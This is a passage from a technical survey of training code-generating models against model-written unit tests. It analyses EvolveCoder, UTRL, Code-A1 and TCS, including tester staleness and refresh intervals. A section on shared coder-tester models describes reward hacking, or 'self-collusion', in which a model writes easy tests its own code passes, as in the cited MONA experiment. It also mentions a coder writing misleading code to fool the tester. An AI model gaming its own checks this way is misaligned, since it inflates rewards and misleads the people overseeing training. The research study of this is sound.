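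A better way of combining the test results cannot fully solve this. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, calculated the best accuracy any selection rule could achieve using only the results of a model's generated tests. With 500 programs per task, this ceiling was 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below the share of tasks with at least one correct program. In the tasks that made up this gap, a correct program and a wrong one had passed and failed exactly the same tests.

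Tests from other models may reach some of the inputs that one tester never tries. In TestSuiteBench, Opus 5's suites alone caught 54% of mutants, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised that to 59%. All three testers missed the other 41%, even though they came from three different companies.

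## Refreshing the tests in rounds: EvolveCoder and UTRL

An unchanged tester seldom catches the bugs it has been missing, even if it writes more tests, because training gives it no feedback on them. Wrong programs that pass its tests contain those bugs, so a refresh uses these programs to write new tests or retrain the tester. EvolveCoder refreshes a stored test suite over several rounds before training begins. UTRL, a system from the Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research, alternates between training the tester and training the coder.

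### How EvolveCoder rebuilds a test suite

Ruan and colleagues started with programming problems from five public collections. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each problem in a harder form and wrote about 20 tests for it. Eight other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then wrote eight programs each. Running all 64 programs on every test gives a table of passes and failures like the one for the list-packing task.

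In each round, the test generator receives two kinds of request. The first is for 20 tests that make good programs fail, using cases that the suite doesn't cover yet. It includes the two programs with the highest pass rates and three whose results differ as much as possible from one another. The second is for 20 tests that tell similar programs apart. It includes five programs with identical or nearly identical results, and each test should be one that at least one of the five passes and at least one fails.

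Programs A and B from the list-packing task give the same results until a test uses the empty list. A generator that reads both programs can detect that B never checks whether the list has a first element.

A filter then removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, since those tests are probably wrong. It also keeps at most five tests from any group with identical results across all 64 programs. The first three tests in the list-packing table would form such a group. Finally, it drops problems that have fewer than five tests left or that more than 60 of the programs solve perfectly.

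To test whether the rounds help, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the suite from each round and averaged its scores on several code benchmarks. Round 0 is the suite before any of these requests.

| Suite used for training | Tests per problem | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 44.8 |
| Round 0 | 10.76 | 18,803 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20.87 | 20,867 | 47.2 |
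| Round 2 | 28.39 | 21,412 | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 35.04 | 21,642 | 49.0 |

The round 0 suite accounts for 1.8 points of the 4.2-point total gain, and the three rounds add the other 2.4. The rounds helped most on LiveCodeBench (3.7 points) and on Aider Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages (3.0 points). They helped least on short Python functions (0.7 points). No benchmark score fell from one round to the next, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend, although Ruan and colleagues give only one score per round and no error margins.

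The cause of the improvement is less clear. The last suite has more than three times as many tests per problem as the first and covers 15% more problems, because new tests brought back some problems that the filter had dropped. The ablation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having more tests, because it doesn't include a suite of 35 tests per problem from a generator that never saw the programs.

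### What a lower pass rate can mean

The share of the pool's programs that pass every test fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over the three rounds. Both better tests and wrong tests could have caused this drop. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate alone does not show that the tests are better, and they cite the training results as further evidence.

It would not take many wrong tests to produce the drop. The pass rate lost 29% of its value while the suite gained about 24 tests per problem. If 1.4% of the added tests were wrong, and each wrong test failed every program that had passed until then, the share of programs still passing would be

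(1 − 0.014)²⁴ ≈ 0.71

which accounts for the whole drop. In TestSuiteBench, 5.6% of the tests from the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference program. The required rate would be higher if wrong tests clustered on a few confusing problems, as they probably do. A suite that had mostly gained wrong tests would also be unlikely to train a better coder in every round. Some mixture of the two explanations seems most plausible.

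Checking the tests against reference solutions would help, but GPT-4.1-mini was allowed to discard parts of the original problems, so the original solutions may not solve the rewritten ones. Ruan and colleagues report no such check and say they cannot guarantee that the tests are correct.

The 10% rule is therefore the main protection against wrong tests. With 64 programs, it deletes any test that six or fewer pass. This works well for problems that most of the pool can solve. If 40 programs are correct, all 40 fail a wrong test, so the test survives only if at least seven of the other 24 return the same wrong output that it lists as correct.

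On a hard problem, the rule can delete the wrong test. Suppose four programs are correct, ten are based on the same misreading of the task, and fifty have other errors. Only the four correct programs pass a sound test that catches every wrong one, so the rule deletes that test. Ten programs pass an unsound test based on the misreading, so the rule keeps it, and those ten can then earn more reward than the correct programs. The filter is least reliable on the problems where the hardest valid tests matter most.

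Asking for tests that separate similar programs can also produce bad tests. If all five programs are correct and the task has only one correct output for each input, they behave identically on every valid input, so only an invalid input can separate them. If the task allows several outputs, a test can also separate them by a detail the task leaves open, such as the order of tied records.

After the last round, the suite stays fixed while the coder trains. Eight of the 64 programs came from Qwen3-4B, so the suite targets errors that this coder makes before training. The larger models' programs may contain some of the subtler errors that it makes later, but none of the 64 comes from a model trained against these tests. The experiment therefore supports starting with a better suite but does not show whether that suite stays useful for longer. Finding out would require another round based on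 the trained coder's programs.

*Adversarial Iterative Unit Test Generation with Large Language Models* presents ADIT, a system that improves tests without waiting for a policy to make mistakes. An attacker model plants subtle bugs that the current tests miss, and a defender model revises the tests until they catch those bugs. ADIT's tests found more bugs than those of earlier methods, but the planted bugs may not resemble the ones a policy learns to make.

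### How UTRL alternates between tester and coder

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents UTRL, which retrains the tester itself. The tester and coder both start as Qwen3-4B and train separately on 15,249 TACO problems, each with a reference solution. The tester takes only the problem as input, not the program.

While the tester trains, the coder's weights stay fixed. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, and the tester writes a suite of tests. The trainer runs the reference solution on every test and counts only the tests it passes as valid. The tester's main reward is the discrimination reward, the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. In the paper's example, three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of them, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

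A validity reward discourages wrong tests:

validity reward = valid tests / max(all tests, 12)

With a plain percentage of valid tests in its place, the tester collapsed into writing a few trivial tests, nearly all of them valid. With the minimum of 12 in the denominator, two valid tests earn only 2/12. The full reward is 0.85 times the discrimination reward plus 0.15 times the validity reward, which for the example gives

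0.85 × 4/6 + 0.15 × 3/12 = 0.60

The coder then trains while the tester's weights stay fixed, though the tester still samples new tests. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. Because the reference solution filters out invalid tests, the reward is misleading only when the tester's tests miss bugs in the program.

This method needs a reference solution for every problem. *ACE*, a framework in which one model alternates between writing programs and writing tests, doesn't need one because it looks only for inputs that make a program crash, raise an exception or run forever. It therefore doesn't detect programs that run normally but give wrong answers.

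In the main UTRL experiment, the tester trained for 50 steps, the coder for 330 and the tester again for 170.

### The tester after 330 steps of coder training

UTRL's schedule provides a direct measurement of staleness. After its first 50 steps, the tester caught 62.6% of the untrained coder's programs on evaluation problems. Its weights then stayed fixed while the coder trained for 330 steps, and by the end the tester caught only 37.5% of the trained coder's programs.

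Some of the drop must come from the coder writing fewer wrong programs. The same problem makes the detection rate in *RLAC* hard to interpret, but here the coder's accuracy is known well enough to correct for it. The trained coder solved 15.3% of the evaluation problems. The starting coder solved about 7%, judging by the accuracies Lee and colleagues report after best-of-32 selection and the gains they attribute to selection. If the rewards and accuracies refer to the same problems, the share of wrong programs that a whole test suite catches is the share of all programs caught divided by the share that are wrong. The last two rows of the table show the results.

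| | Before coder training | After coder training | After retraining the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's accuracy | about 7% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Programs caught | 62.6% | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Wrong programs caught | 67% | 44% | 53% |
| Passing programs that are wrong | 81% | 76% | 72% |

If the catch rate had stayed at 67%, the tester would still have caught 57% of the trained coder's programs. The coder's higher accuracy therefore explains only about a fifth of the drop. The tester did not change, so the rest comes from a change in the kind of errors the coder makes. The estimate does not depend much on the starting accuracy, since a value of 5% or 10% would give an initial catch rate of 66% or 70%.

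As in the reweighting example, the share of passing programs that are wrong improved slightly while the catch rate fell, here by 23 points.

We can't tell from these figures whether the coder learned to make errors that this particular tester misses or made subtler errors as it improved. Lee and colleagues could find out, because they also trained a copy of the coder on TACO's own tests, an average of 202 per evaluation problem, and it reached a similar accuracy of 15.9%. If the frozen tester also caught only about 44% of that copy's wrong programs, training against the tester would not be the cause of the low catch rate.

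Slow programs may account for some of the missed errors. UTRL counts a program as failing if it runs for more than ten seconds, but a correct program that is too slow only on large inputs will pass any suite of small inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* points out that language models have trouble writing very large inputs directly, so retraining a tester that writes its inputs out in full may do little to expose such programs.

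### A stale tester and a successful coder

Despite the drop in catch rate, the coder finished only 0.6 percentage points behind the one trained on TACO's tests, or about six of the 945 evaluation problems. Lee and colleagues also trained a coder on tests from GPT-4o, and that coder's accuracy levelled off below 12%.

UTRL concludes on its project page that adaptive tests drive continued improvement and that a strong but static source of tests is not enough. Its training details do not support this. The coder trained in a single phase against the tester from the first round, so its tester was as static as GPT-4o. The tester's second round came afterwards and could not have affected the result.

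Both testers in this comparison were frozen, but they differed in quality. Picking the best of 32 Qwen3-8B programs with tests from UTRL's first-round tester gave 13.8% accuracy, compared with 10.9% with GPT-4o's tests, so GPT-4o's tests were weaker before any coder had trained on them. The result fits the CURE experiment, in which a good frozen tester remained useful for 150 steps, and extends that finding to 330 steps.

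Training against a suite that catches 44% of wrong programs can evidently still improve a coder that is wrong 85% of the time. Training stopped there, so we don't know how much longer this coder would have kept improving.

### What the second round added

The tester's discrimination reward rose by only about 0.02 in the first round before levelling off. In the second round, against the trained coder, it rose from 0.375 to 0.447, a gain of about 0.07. The second round recovered a little over a third of the tester's earlier loss in estimated catch rate. A third round brought no notable improvement.

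Lee and colleagues also used both versions of the tester to pick the best of 32 programs from four models.

| Model that wrote the programs | Accuracy, first-round tester | Accuracy, second-round tester |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 16.7% |

The second-round tester did better with all four coders, by 5 to 13 problems out of 945. This suggests the tester did not merely adapt to one coder at the expense of the others. But the four comparisons use the same problems, so they are not independent.

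The larger gain in the second round may not come from the harder programs alone. That round was more than three times as long as the first and used five times the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. A control would retrain the first-round tester with the second round's settings on programs from the original coder. The early plateau in the first round doesn't replace this control, because it occurred at the lower learning rate.

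An experiment with the tester's reward also suggests that much of the tester's skill depends little on the coder. Before training, using Qwen3-4B's tests to choose among Qwen3-8B's 32 attempts yielded a correct program on 9.8% of the problems. Training with only the validity reward, which ignores the coder's programs, raised this to 13.1%. Adding the discrimination reward raised it to 13.8%, the same as the first-round tester's score in the table. Most of the initial improvement came from learning to write valid tests, much as in ATGen.

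Test validity matters more in selection, where nothing filters out invalid tests. In UTRL's coder training, the reference solution does filter them, so finding inputs that expose the coder's current errors matters more. The selection scores may therefore understate what a refresh contributes to the reward. They could also overstate it if the second round mainly taught the tester to predict more outputs correctly. Lee and colleagues don't report the experiment that would settle this, which is to continue training the coder with the refreshed tester in one run and the old tester in another.

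UTRL predicts that a larger tester would keep improving over more rounds. After one round of 100 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter tester's tests selected correct programs about as often as those of the smaller tester after two rounds: 15.0% against 14.9% for Qwen3-8B's programs, and 17.7% against 17.3% for Qwen3-14B's. A stronger tester can thus initially match a weaker one that has been refreshed, but it would presumably go stale too without further rounds.

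### Choosing the interval between refreshes

Refreshing too rarely leaves the coder with a stale tester, while refreshing too often spends computation on a tester that has little new to learn. A simplified calculation shows how these costs balance. Suppose that a refresh costs as much as F steps of coder training and fully restores the catch rate. After it, the coder learns more slowly with every step, losing a fraction k of its initial speed each time. If the next refresh comes after T steps, the average loss per step is

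F/T + kT/2

The first term spreads the cost of the refresh over the interval, and the second is the average slowdown. Their sum is smallest when

T = √(2F/k)

In UTRL, the estimated catch rate lost about 34% of its value over 330 steps. In Rad and colleagues' model, learning speed is proportional to the catch rate when all tests are sound, so k is about 0.00104. The best interval between refreshes is then about 310 steps if a refresh takes the equivalent of 50 steps, and about 570 if it takes the equivalent of 170. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the steps a refresh takes, so halving those steps shortens the interval by only 29%.

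These numbers are only a guide. UTRL's refresh restored only about a third of the lost catch rate, and a less effective refresh is worth doing less often. The catch rate may also fall fastest at the beginning, as in the reweighting example, which would favour an early refresh. The formula counts only lost speed, but a stored suite or a complete blind spot can stop progress entirely. Short intervals make sense when each update takes little compute, and in Code-A1, Wang and colleagues update the tester at every training step.

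The tester also needs enough wrong programs to learn from in each refresh. The discrimination reward can't exceed the share of programs that are wrong. If a coder is right 95% of the time on every problem, all eight sampled programs are correct for 66% of the problems, and the tester can't learn to find errors from those. Later refreshes therefore need to sample more programs per problem or select problems that the coder still gets wrong.

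Waiting too long to refresh the tester can make it hard for the coder to recover. Suppose an error the old tester missed has spread to nearly all of the coder's programs for some problem, and the refreshed tester catches it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the coder can learn from a group of programs only if at least one passes. If 5% of its programs are still correct, a group of eight contains a correct one 34% of the time. If only 0.5% are correct, that falls to 4%, and every program in nearly every group gets a reward of zero.

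A trainer can refresh the tests when their catch rate on the coder's current programs has dropped by a chosen amount, such as ten points, rather than at a fixed interval. Measuring the drop requires a set of problems with trusted tests that neither model trains on. UTRL already reserves 1,000 problems for validation. Even with one wrong program from each, a catch rate near 67% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a ten-point drop would be easy to detect.

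Refreshing the tester can lower the coder's training reward even when the coder has not changed. In UTRL, retraining the tester lowered the share of the same coder's programs that passed all valid tests from 62.5% to 55.3%. A trainer who compares rewards from before and after a refresh could wrongly conclude that the coder got worse when the tester had improved.

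## Updating the tester at every training step: Code-A1

Code-A1 updates the tester at every training step. Its coder and tester are separate models that start from the same checkpoint, and both learn from every batch of problems. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 9,688 difficult Python problems, each with a reference solution. Each run lasted 111 steps and covered every problem about three times.

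### Opposed rewards

For each problem, the coder writes eight programs. The tester reads the problem and one program at a time, and writes eight suites of five tests for each program. The tester's prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", even those without bugs, and includes an instruction to provide inputs on which the program doesn't meet the requirements.

The trainer grades each program on the tests written for it and on the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed. Before grading, the trainer uses the reference solution to correct any wrong expected outputs, but the tester still loses some credit for them.

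Let p_old be a program's pass rate on the stored tests and p_new its pass rate on a new suite. The coder's reward is

½ · (p_old + average p_new)

where the average covers the program's eight suites. If the Mistake Book has no tests for the problem, the reward is just the average p_new.

The tester's reward for a suite combines validity and difficulty:

w · v + (1 − w) · a

Here v is the share of the tester's tests that were valid as written, and w is the weight on validity, normally 0.5. The difficulty term a is ½ · (p_old − p_new + 1), or 1 − p_new if the Mistake Book is empty for that problem. A higher p_new raises the coder's reward and lowers the tester's.

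Wang and colleagues intend p_old to reward tests for being harder than the old ones, but it can't do this with GRPO. The tester's update compares only suites for the same program, so p_old adds the same amount to every reward in the group and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only the factor of ½ remains, which halves the weight of difficulty relative to validity once the problem has stored tests.

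The table shows the consequence for a made-up program that passes 75% of its stored tests.

| New suite | Valid as written | Program passes | Reward, no stored tests | Reward, with stored tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Hard, one wrong output | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hard, two wrong outputs | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both hard suites score higher than the easy one without stored tests, but the hard suite with two wrong outputs scores lower than the easy one once stored tests are included. The Mistake Book should therefore make the tester somewhat more cautious. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the 1.5-billion-parameter tester's accuracy fell from 27.05% to 25.50%, and the share of mutants its valid tests caught rose from 26.41% to 27.41%. Both changes are in the expected direction but small.

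The choice of w matters more. With w = 0, the tester got no reward for predicting outputs correctly. Its responses became more random and training became unstable. Its combined score, the product of accuracy and mutants caught, ended at 3.94%, compared with 3.63% for the untrained tester and 7.14% with w = 0.5. With w = 1, the tester got no reward for exposing bugs and settled on trivial tests, which inflated the coder's reward.

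In another run, the tester wrote only inputs, and a reference solution supplied every output. The coder's average score across three benchmarks fell by just 0.36 points, to 56.59, but the tester's accuracy dropped to 11.18%, below its starting value of 16.29%. As in the ATGen experiments, predicting outputs matters much less for the reward when a reference solution can supply them.

### Why a shared model might write easy tests

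Suppose that a single model writes both the code and the tests, reads the code before testing it, and learns to increase the sum of the two rewards. With w = 0.5 and no stored tests, that sum is

p_new + 0.5 · v + 0.5 · (1 − p_new) = 0.5 + 0.5 · v + 0.5 · p_new

When one model is both coder and tester, an easier test lowers its tester reward by half a point for every point it adds to its coder reward. The model therefore gets the highest total reward by writing valid tests that its own program is sure to pass, which Wang and colleagues call self-collusion. Using two separate models avoids this because only the tester's reward is used to update the tester's weights.

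*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed in a related experiment that a model can learn to write tests that are too easy on its own code. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for short Python problems and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct tests that were too simple, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its training reward rose, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. The result held across ten random seeds.

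Farquhar and colleagues then changed only how training assigned credit, so that writing tests no longer earned credit for the code's later success. The same model earned less reward in training but did much better on the held-out tests. Separating the credit was enough to prevent collusion without using separate models. Unlike in Code-A1, the model wrote its tests before the code and gained nothing from exposing bugs. Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

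GRPO can separate credit in a similar way if it compares test suites only with other test suites. An easy suite then scores below a harder one, even when the same model also wrote the program. Behavior learned in one role could still carry over to the other through the shared weights, but the model would no longer learn to maximize the sum above.

Wang and colleagues did not test the case they warn about, in which a shared model reads its own code. Their self-play baseline uses one model for both roles but hides the code when it writes tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, this baseline averaged 55.88 and Code-A1 averaged 56.95. But when they hid the code from Code-A1's separate tester, its coder averaged only 55.00. In these runs, the benefit came from letting the tester see the code, and separating the models brought no visible gain by itself. With five tests per function, the self-play model's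 tests also caught slightly more mutants than Code-A1's at all three model sizes. Xu and colleagues also found that a model trained in both roles selected its own programs more accurately than a separately trained tester did (20.52% against 18.79% on TACO).

Even with a separate tester, the coder might also make testing easier by writing misleading comments or needlessly complex code, which the tester could misread. Updating the tester should help, since it earns more reward when such code doesn't mislead it.

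### Live updating against stored tests

Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter coder on stored tests from several sources, which is the comparison most relevant to staleness. Each score is the average over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks.

| Source of tests | Average score | Gain over untrained coder |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.21 | |
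| Stored, from the untrained tester | 55.40 | 4.19 |
| Stored, from a tester that only imitated human tests | 56.22 | 5.01 |
| Stored, written by people | 56.23 | 5.02 |
| Stored, from the finished Code-A1 tester | 56.75 | 5.54 |
| Live, from a tester updated at every step | 56.95 | 5.74 |

Live updating scored 1.55 points higher than stored tests from the untrained tester. Stored tests from the finished tester achieved 1.35 points of that gain, so live updating added the remaining 0.20. That 0.20 is an average across three benchmarks. Compared with the finished tester's stored tests, live updating scored 1.02 points higher on HumanEval+, 0.65 higher on BigCodeBench and 1.09 lower on MBPP+.

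Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They average 32 samples per problem, which reduces the noise in measuring one trained model but not the variation between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points after code training with 7-billion-parameter models. That was on a single, harder benchmark, and an average of three benchmarks probably varies less.

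If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The true effect of live updating could plausibly lie between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 1.6. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that establishing a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds when runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Establishing a 0.2-point gain with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would take just as many, because the ratio of gain to standard deviation is the same.

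Even if the gap is real, it can't be attributed to the tester's updates alone, because the live coder also had the Mistake Book and its tester read each new program. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the live coder's score to 55.78, almost a point below the score with the finished tester's stored tests. Hiding the code from the tester lowered it to 55.00, below even the score with the untrained tester's stored tests. Frequent updates evidently did not guarantee a better reward than a good stored suite. A cleaner experiment would freeze the finished tester and use it to train a fresh copy of the coder, keeping the Mistake Book and letting the tester read each new program.

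The stored tests came from the finished tester, which had trained for 111 steps against a coder that started from the same checkpoint, so they may already cover errors that such a coder makes late in training. The experiment therefore supports training a tester against a coder more clearly than it supports continuing to update the tester.

Staleness would be expected to cause only a small gap in such a short run. UTRL's estimated catch rate fell by about a third over 330 steps. At that pace, it would fall by about 11% over 111 steps, for an average loss of 6% across the run. If the coder's gain shrank in proportion, staleness would reduce it by about 0.3 of its 5.7 points. This is only a rough guide because steps in the two systems differ so much, but Code-A1 may have stopped before staleness could matter.

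Wang and colleagues' training curves give little support to the claim on their project page that fixed human tests "quickly become saturated". The coder's reward under live tests closely tracked its reward under human tests. If human tests had become too easy while live tests stayed difficult, the two rewards should have diverged. The advantage of live tests over human tests also did not grow with the strength of the coder. It was 0.72 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.01 with 3 billion and 0.35 with 7 billion.

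### Old and updated testers as selectors

Wang and colleagues also paired each of two coders with each of two testers, all with 3 billion parameters. Each coder wrote 16 programs per problem, and each tester wrote 16 test suites from the problem description alone. The program that passed the most distinct tests became the answer.

| Coder | No selection | Untrained tester | Updated tester |
|---|---|---|---|
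| Untrained | 60.84 | 65.13 (+4.29) | 65.82 (+4.98) |
| Trained with Code-A1 | 66.15 | 67.45 (+1.30) | 67.81 (+1.66) |

The untrained tester helped the trained coder less than a third as much as the untrained one. Staleness would produce this pattern.

However, the updated tester's contribution fell almost as steeply, from 4.98 points to 1.66, even though that tester had trained against this coder. Its advantage over the untrained tester shrank from 0.69 points to 0.36, whereas it should have been largest with the trained coder if staleness were the main cause. The advantage grew as a proportion of the gain from selection, from 16% to 28%, but these differences are very small. On HumanEval+, selecting with the updated tester solved exactly one more of the 164 problems than selecting with the untrained tester, whichever coder was used.

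Much of the decline may come from the coder. Selection helps only on problems where some of the 16 programs are right and others wrong. Suppose the untrained coder always solves 50% of the problems, solves another 22% half the time and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 61%, and a perfect tester could add 11 points. If training raises the first group to 60% and cuts the second to 12%, accuracy is 66% and a perfect tester could add only 6. A tester that captures 39% of the possible gain would add 4.3 points before training and 2.3 after, even though it is no worse at telling right programs from wrong ones.

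Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's samples more alike, which shrinks the middle group. If the trained coder also stopped solving a few problems it used to solve occasionally, the gain would fall further. Wang and colleagues do not report how often at least one of the 16 programs was correct. That figure would show how much each tester could have gained and how much of that gain it missed.

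### What the Mistake Book keeps and drops

The Mistake Book begins to affect rewards at step 38, when problems come up for a second time. Wang and colleagues credit it with preventing the coder from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed. It may also help by applying the same stored tests to all eight programs. The tester writes a separate suite for each program, so it may expose a bug in one and miss the same bug in another.

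Each stored test has a counter that rises when a program fails the test and falls when one passes, and the test is removed when its counter reaches zero. Sample entries have counts as high as 12, although each problem comes up only about three times, so several programs must be able to change a count in one visit. If each of the eight programs counts separately, a test's counter drops by four when six programs pass it and two fail. A test with a count of 4 would then be removed even though a quarter of the programs still failed it.

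Removing passed tests saves computation and keeps half of the coder's reward focused on cases that have recently caused trouble. But a bug may return after its tests are removed. The tester would then have to find it again, and the coder could repeatedly fix one group of bugs while another comes back. Code-A1's runs were too short to show this, because a test added at the first visit and removed at the second can be missing only from the third. In a longer run, a trainer could keep a sample of retired tests and run them occasionally, which takes much less computation than writing new ones.

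A store of failures also leaves out the cases that the coder already handled correctly. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, show how a correction can go too far. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most n" as "below n", then tried to correct it with tasks where the misreading gives a wrong answer. In the run with the fastest correction, the share of right answers on such tasks rose from 3% to 58% after three rounds. But the model also began to count numbers above the limit. On lists that did not contain n, where the old misreading had given the right answer, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38%.

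Chauhan and colleagues could not tell whether the one-sided tasks caused this, because some of the reasoning the model trained on also contained the new error. The same could happen with a store of failed tests, since a program that overcorrects may pass all of them. In Code-A1, newly written tests provide the other half of the reward and might catch the overcorrection. Keeping some tests that earlier programs passed would protect against it more reliably.

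### A blind spot in the three-sum task

The task of finding triples that sum to zero shows what the tester learned. An early program for this task sorts the list, fixes one number, and moves two pointers inward from the ends of the remaining list. When it finds a triple, it moves both pointers by one place without skipping equal numbers, so it wrongly returns (−2, 1, 1) twice for the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

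Before training, the tester's eight sample tests included a list of four zeros. The faulty program passes this test, even though the list is all duplicates, because the pointers meet before they reach a second copy. After training, six of the eight sample tests would expose the bug. Training therefore fixed a weakness that the tester had from the start. This example does not show the coder moving toward errors that a frozen tester misses, and one sample from each tester is too little to estimate how often either would have found the bug.

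The same example shows a weakness in the grading. The task does not specify an order for the triples, but the tests require the returned list to match the reference's exactly, so a program that returns all the right triples in a different order fails.

### What Code-A1 depends on

The main limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that Code-A1 needs a reference solution. The reference also makes it safer to let the tester see the code, because its outputs replace any wrong ones that the tester copies from faulty code. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

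Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might one day replace the reference. Fan and colleagues warn that training on a model's agreement with itself can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong. Training on a model's own answers failed almost completely in the "at most n" experiment, where Chauhan and colleagues had the model write a task and a program, then used the program's output as the correct answer. They audited 1,302 tasks for the misreading of "at most n", and every answer contained it. After three rounds of training on such answers, the model was right at most 3% of the time in each of four runs. When the programs came from a copy of the model without the misreading, it was right between 23% and 58% of the time.

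That copy was an unusually good source of answers because Chauhan and colleagues knew in advance that it did not share the error. There is no such assurance when the answer is whatever output most of one coder's programs agree on. If most of them misread the task in the same way, they will agree on a wrong output, and a tester that finds the right one will lose credit.

Code-A1 has so far trained only on single Python functions, with tests that check one call at a time. This excludes programs that keep state between calls or that read input and print output. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for longer programs or other languages.

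Continual updating can also move training away from the errors that matter in practice. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, one model learned both to create and to fix bugs, and the bugs it created became less like those in real code. The model got better at repairing its own bugs and worse at repairing real ones. Code-A1 has some protection against this because its tester targets programs the coder wrote. But its reward does not favour realistic inputs over strange ones, so a longer run would need regular evaluation of the coder on tests from outside the system.

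## One model as coder and tester, with a rolling buffer of recent errors

Code-A1 keeps its tester current by training it as a second model at every step. Test Cases Scaling (TCS), for which Xu and colleagues derived their selection bound, trains one model as both coder and tester. The model is trained to write tests using wrong programs it recently wrote. Xu and colleagues trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, one with 1.5 billion parameters for 450 steps and one with 7 billion for 200. They used 6,318 TACO problems, each with at least 50 tests and a solution that passes them all.

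### How the buffer works

Each training batch mixes two kinds of prompt. In the first, the model is given a programming problem and writes a program to solve it. In the second, it is given a problem and a program, and writes a single test that might expose an error. The trainer stores programs from the first kind of prompt in a buffer and uses them to build the test-writing prompts. It removes a program from the buffer after using it in a test-writing prompt, or once the program is older than a set number of steps.

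Xu and colleagues do not give that number or compare different values, so we can't tell from their results how fresh the programs need to be. By a rough calculation, the exact value may not matter much. In UTRL, the frozen tester lost about 0.1% of its estimated catch rate per step. If the buffer kept programs for 100 steps, the average program would be about 50 steps old, and a tester trained on them would lag by about 5%. With a 10-step window, the lag would be 0.5%.

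The buffer probably doesn't need to cover many training steps to hold enough wrong programs. A batch has 128 prompts with 16 answers each. If half the prompts asked for programs and half of those programs were wrong, one step would produce 512 wrong programs, while the next step's test-writing prompts would need only 64. The main reason to keep older programs is variety, because 16 attempts at one problem often share the same mistake.

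Training has two stages:

- In stage 1, the buffer accepts any program that runs. A test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution agrees with its expected output and the test doesn't copy an example from the problem statement.
- In stage 2, the buffer accepts only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. A test earns 1 only if it meets the stage 1 conditions and also makes the wrong program fail. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure.

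The trainer switches stages when about 75% of the tests in a training batch are correct, roughly when progress in stage 1 slows down. The smaller model reached this point at step 200 and the larger one at step 40. The trainer then empties the buffer, since many of the programs in it are correct and no correct test could make them fail.

Starting directly with stage 2 failed because successes were too rare. If 1% of the model's tests break the program, only 15% of GRPO's groups of 16 contain a success to learn from. At 10%, 81% of groups do.

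Stage 1 alone was not enough either. Xu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each TACO evaluation problem and discarded those that failed one trusted test. When the model had been trained with only the stage 1 reward, using its own tests to choose among the remaining programs raised accuracy from 35.83% to 36.70%. After both stages of training, the same method raised accuracy from 36.26% to 39.40%.

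The average reward in stage 2 is also a running estimate of c̄ₜ, the catch rate on the policy's current errors, apart from the small effect of the rule against copying. Training produces this estimate without a separate measurement. However, it covers only training problems and doesn't separate changes in the tester from changes in the errors.

### Two tests the model wrote

In one of the paper's examples, the input lists some of the scores during a football match in order, and the task is to find the largest possible number of draws on the scoreboard. The faulty program counts a draw twice if it ends one interval and begins the next. The model's test gives the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3. The correct answer is 4, but the program counts 2:2 twice and returns 5.

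The second example is a card game in which Takahashi and Aoki take turns playing a card and may then pick up a lower one from the table. The program has to name the winner. Three of 32 programs passed all the public tests, which are printed with the problem. One generated test eliminated two of the three, leaving the only correct program.

This success is weak evidence that the model found the bug. The program shown in the paper omits the option of playing a card without picking one up, but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention this. Instead, the model looks for a game that Takahashi wins, and misstates the rules. Its expected output is correct, but there are only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time, and training rewards a test that is right by luck as much as a well-reasoned one.

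### Fixed and current training data

Xu and colleagues compare TCS with training on a fixed dataset. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote 32 answers per problem. The smaller models then imitated its correct programs, along with tests that the reference solution had confirmed and that exposed one of the larger model's wrong programs. Both methods trained on verified counterexamples, but only TCS took them from the current policy.

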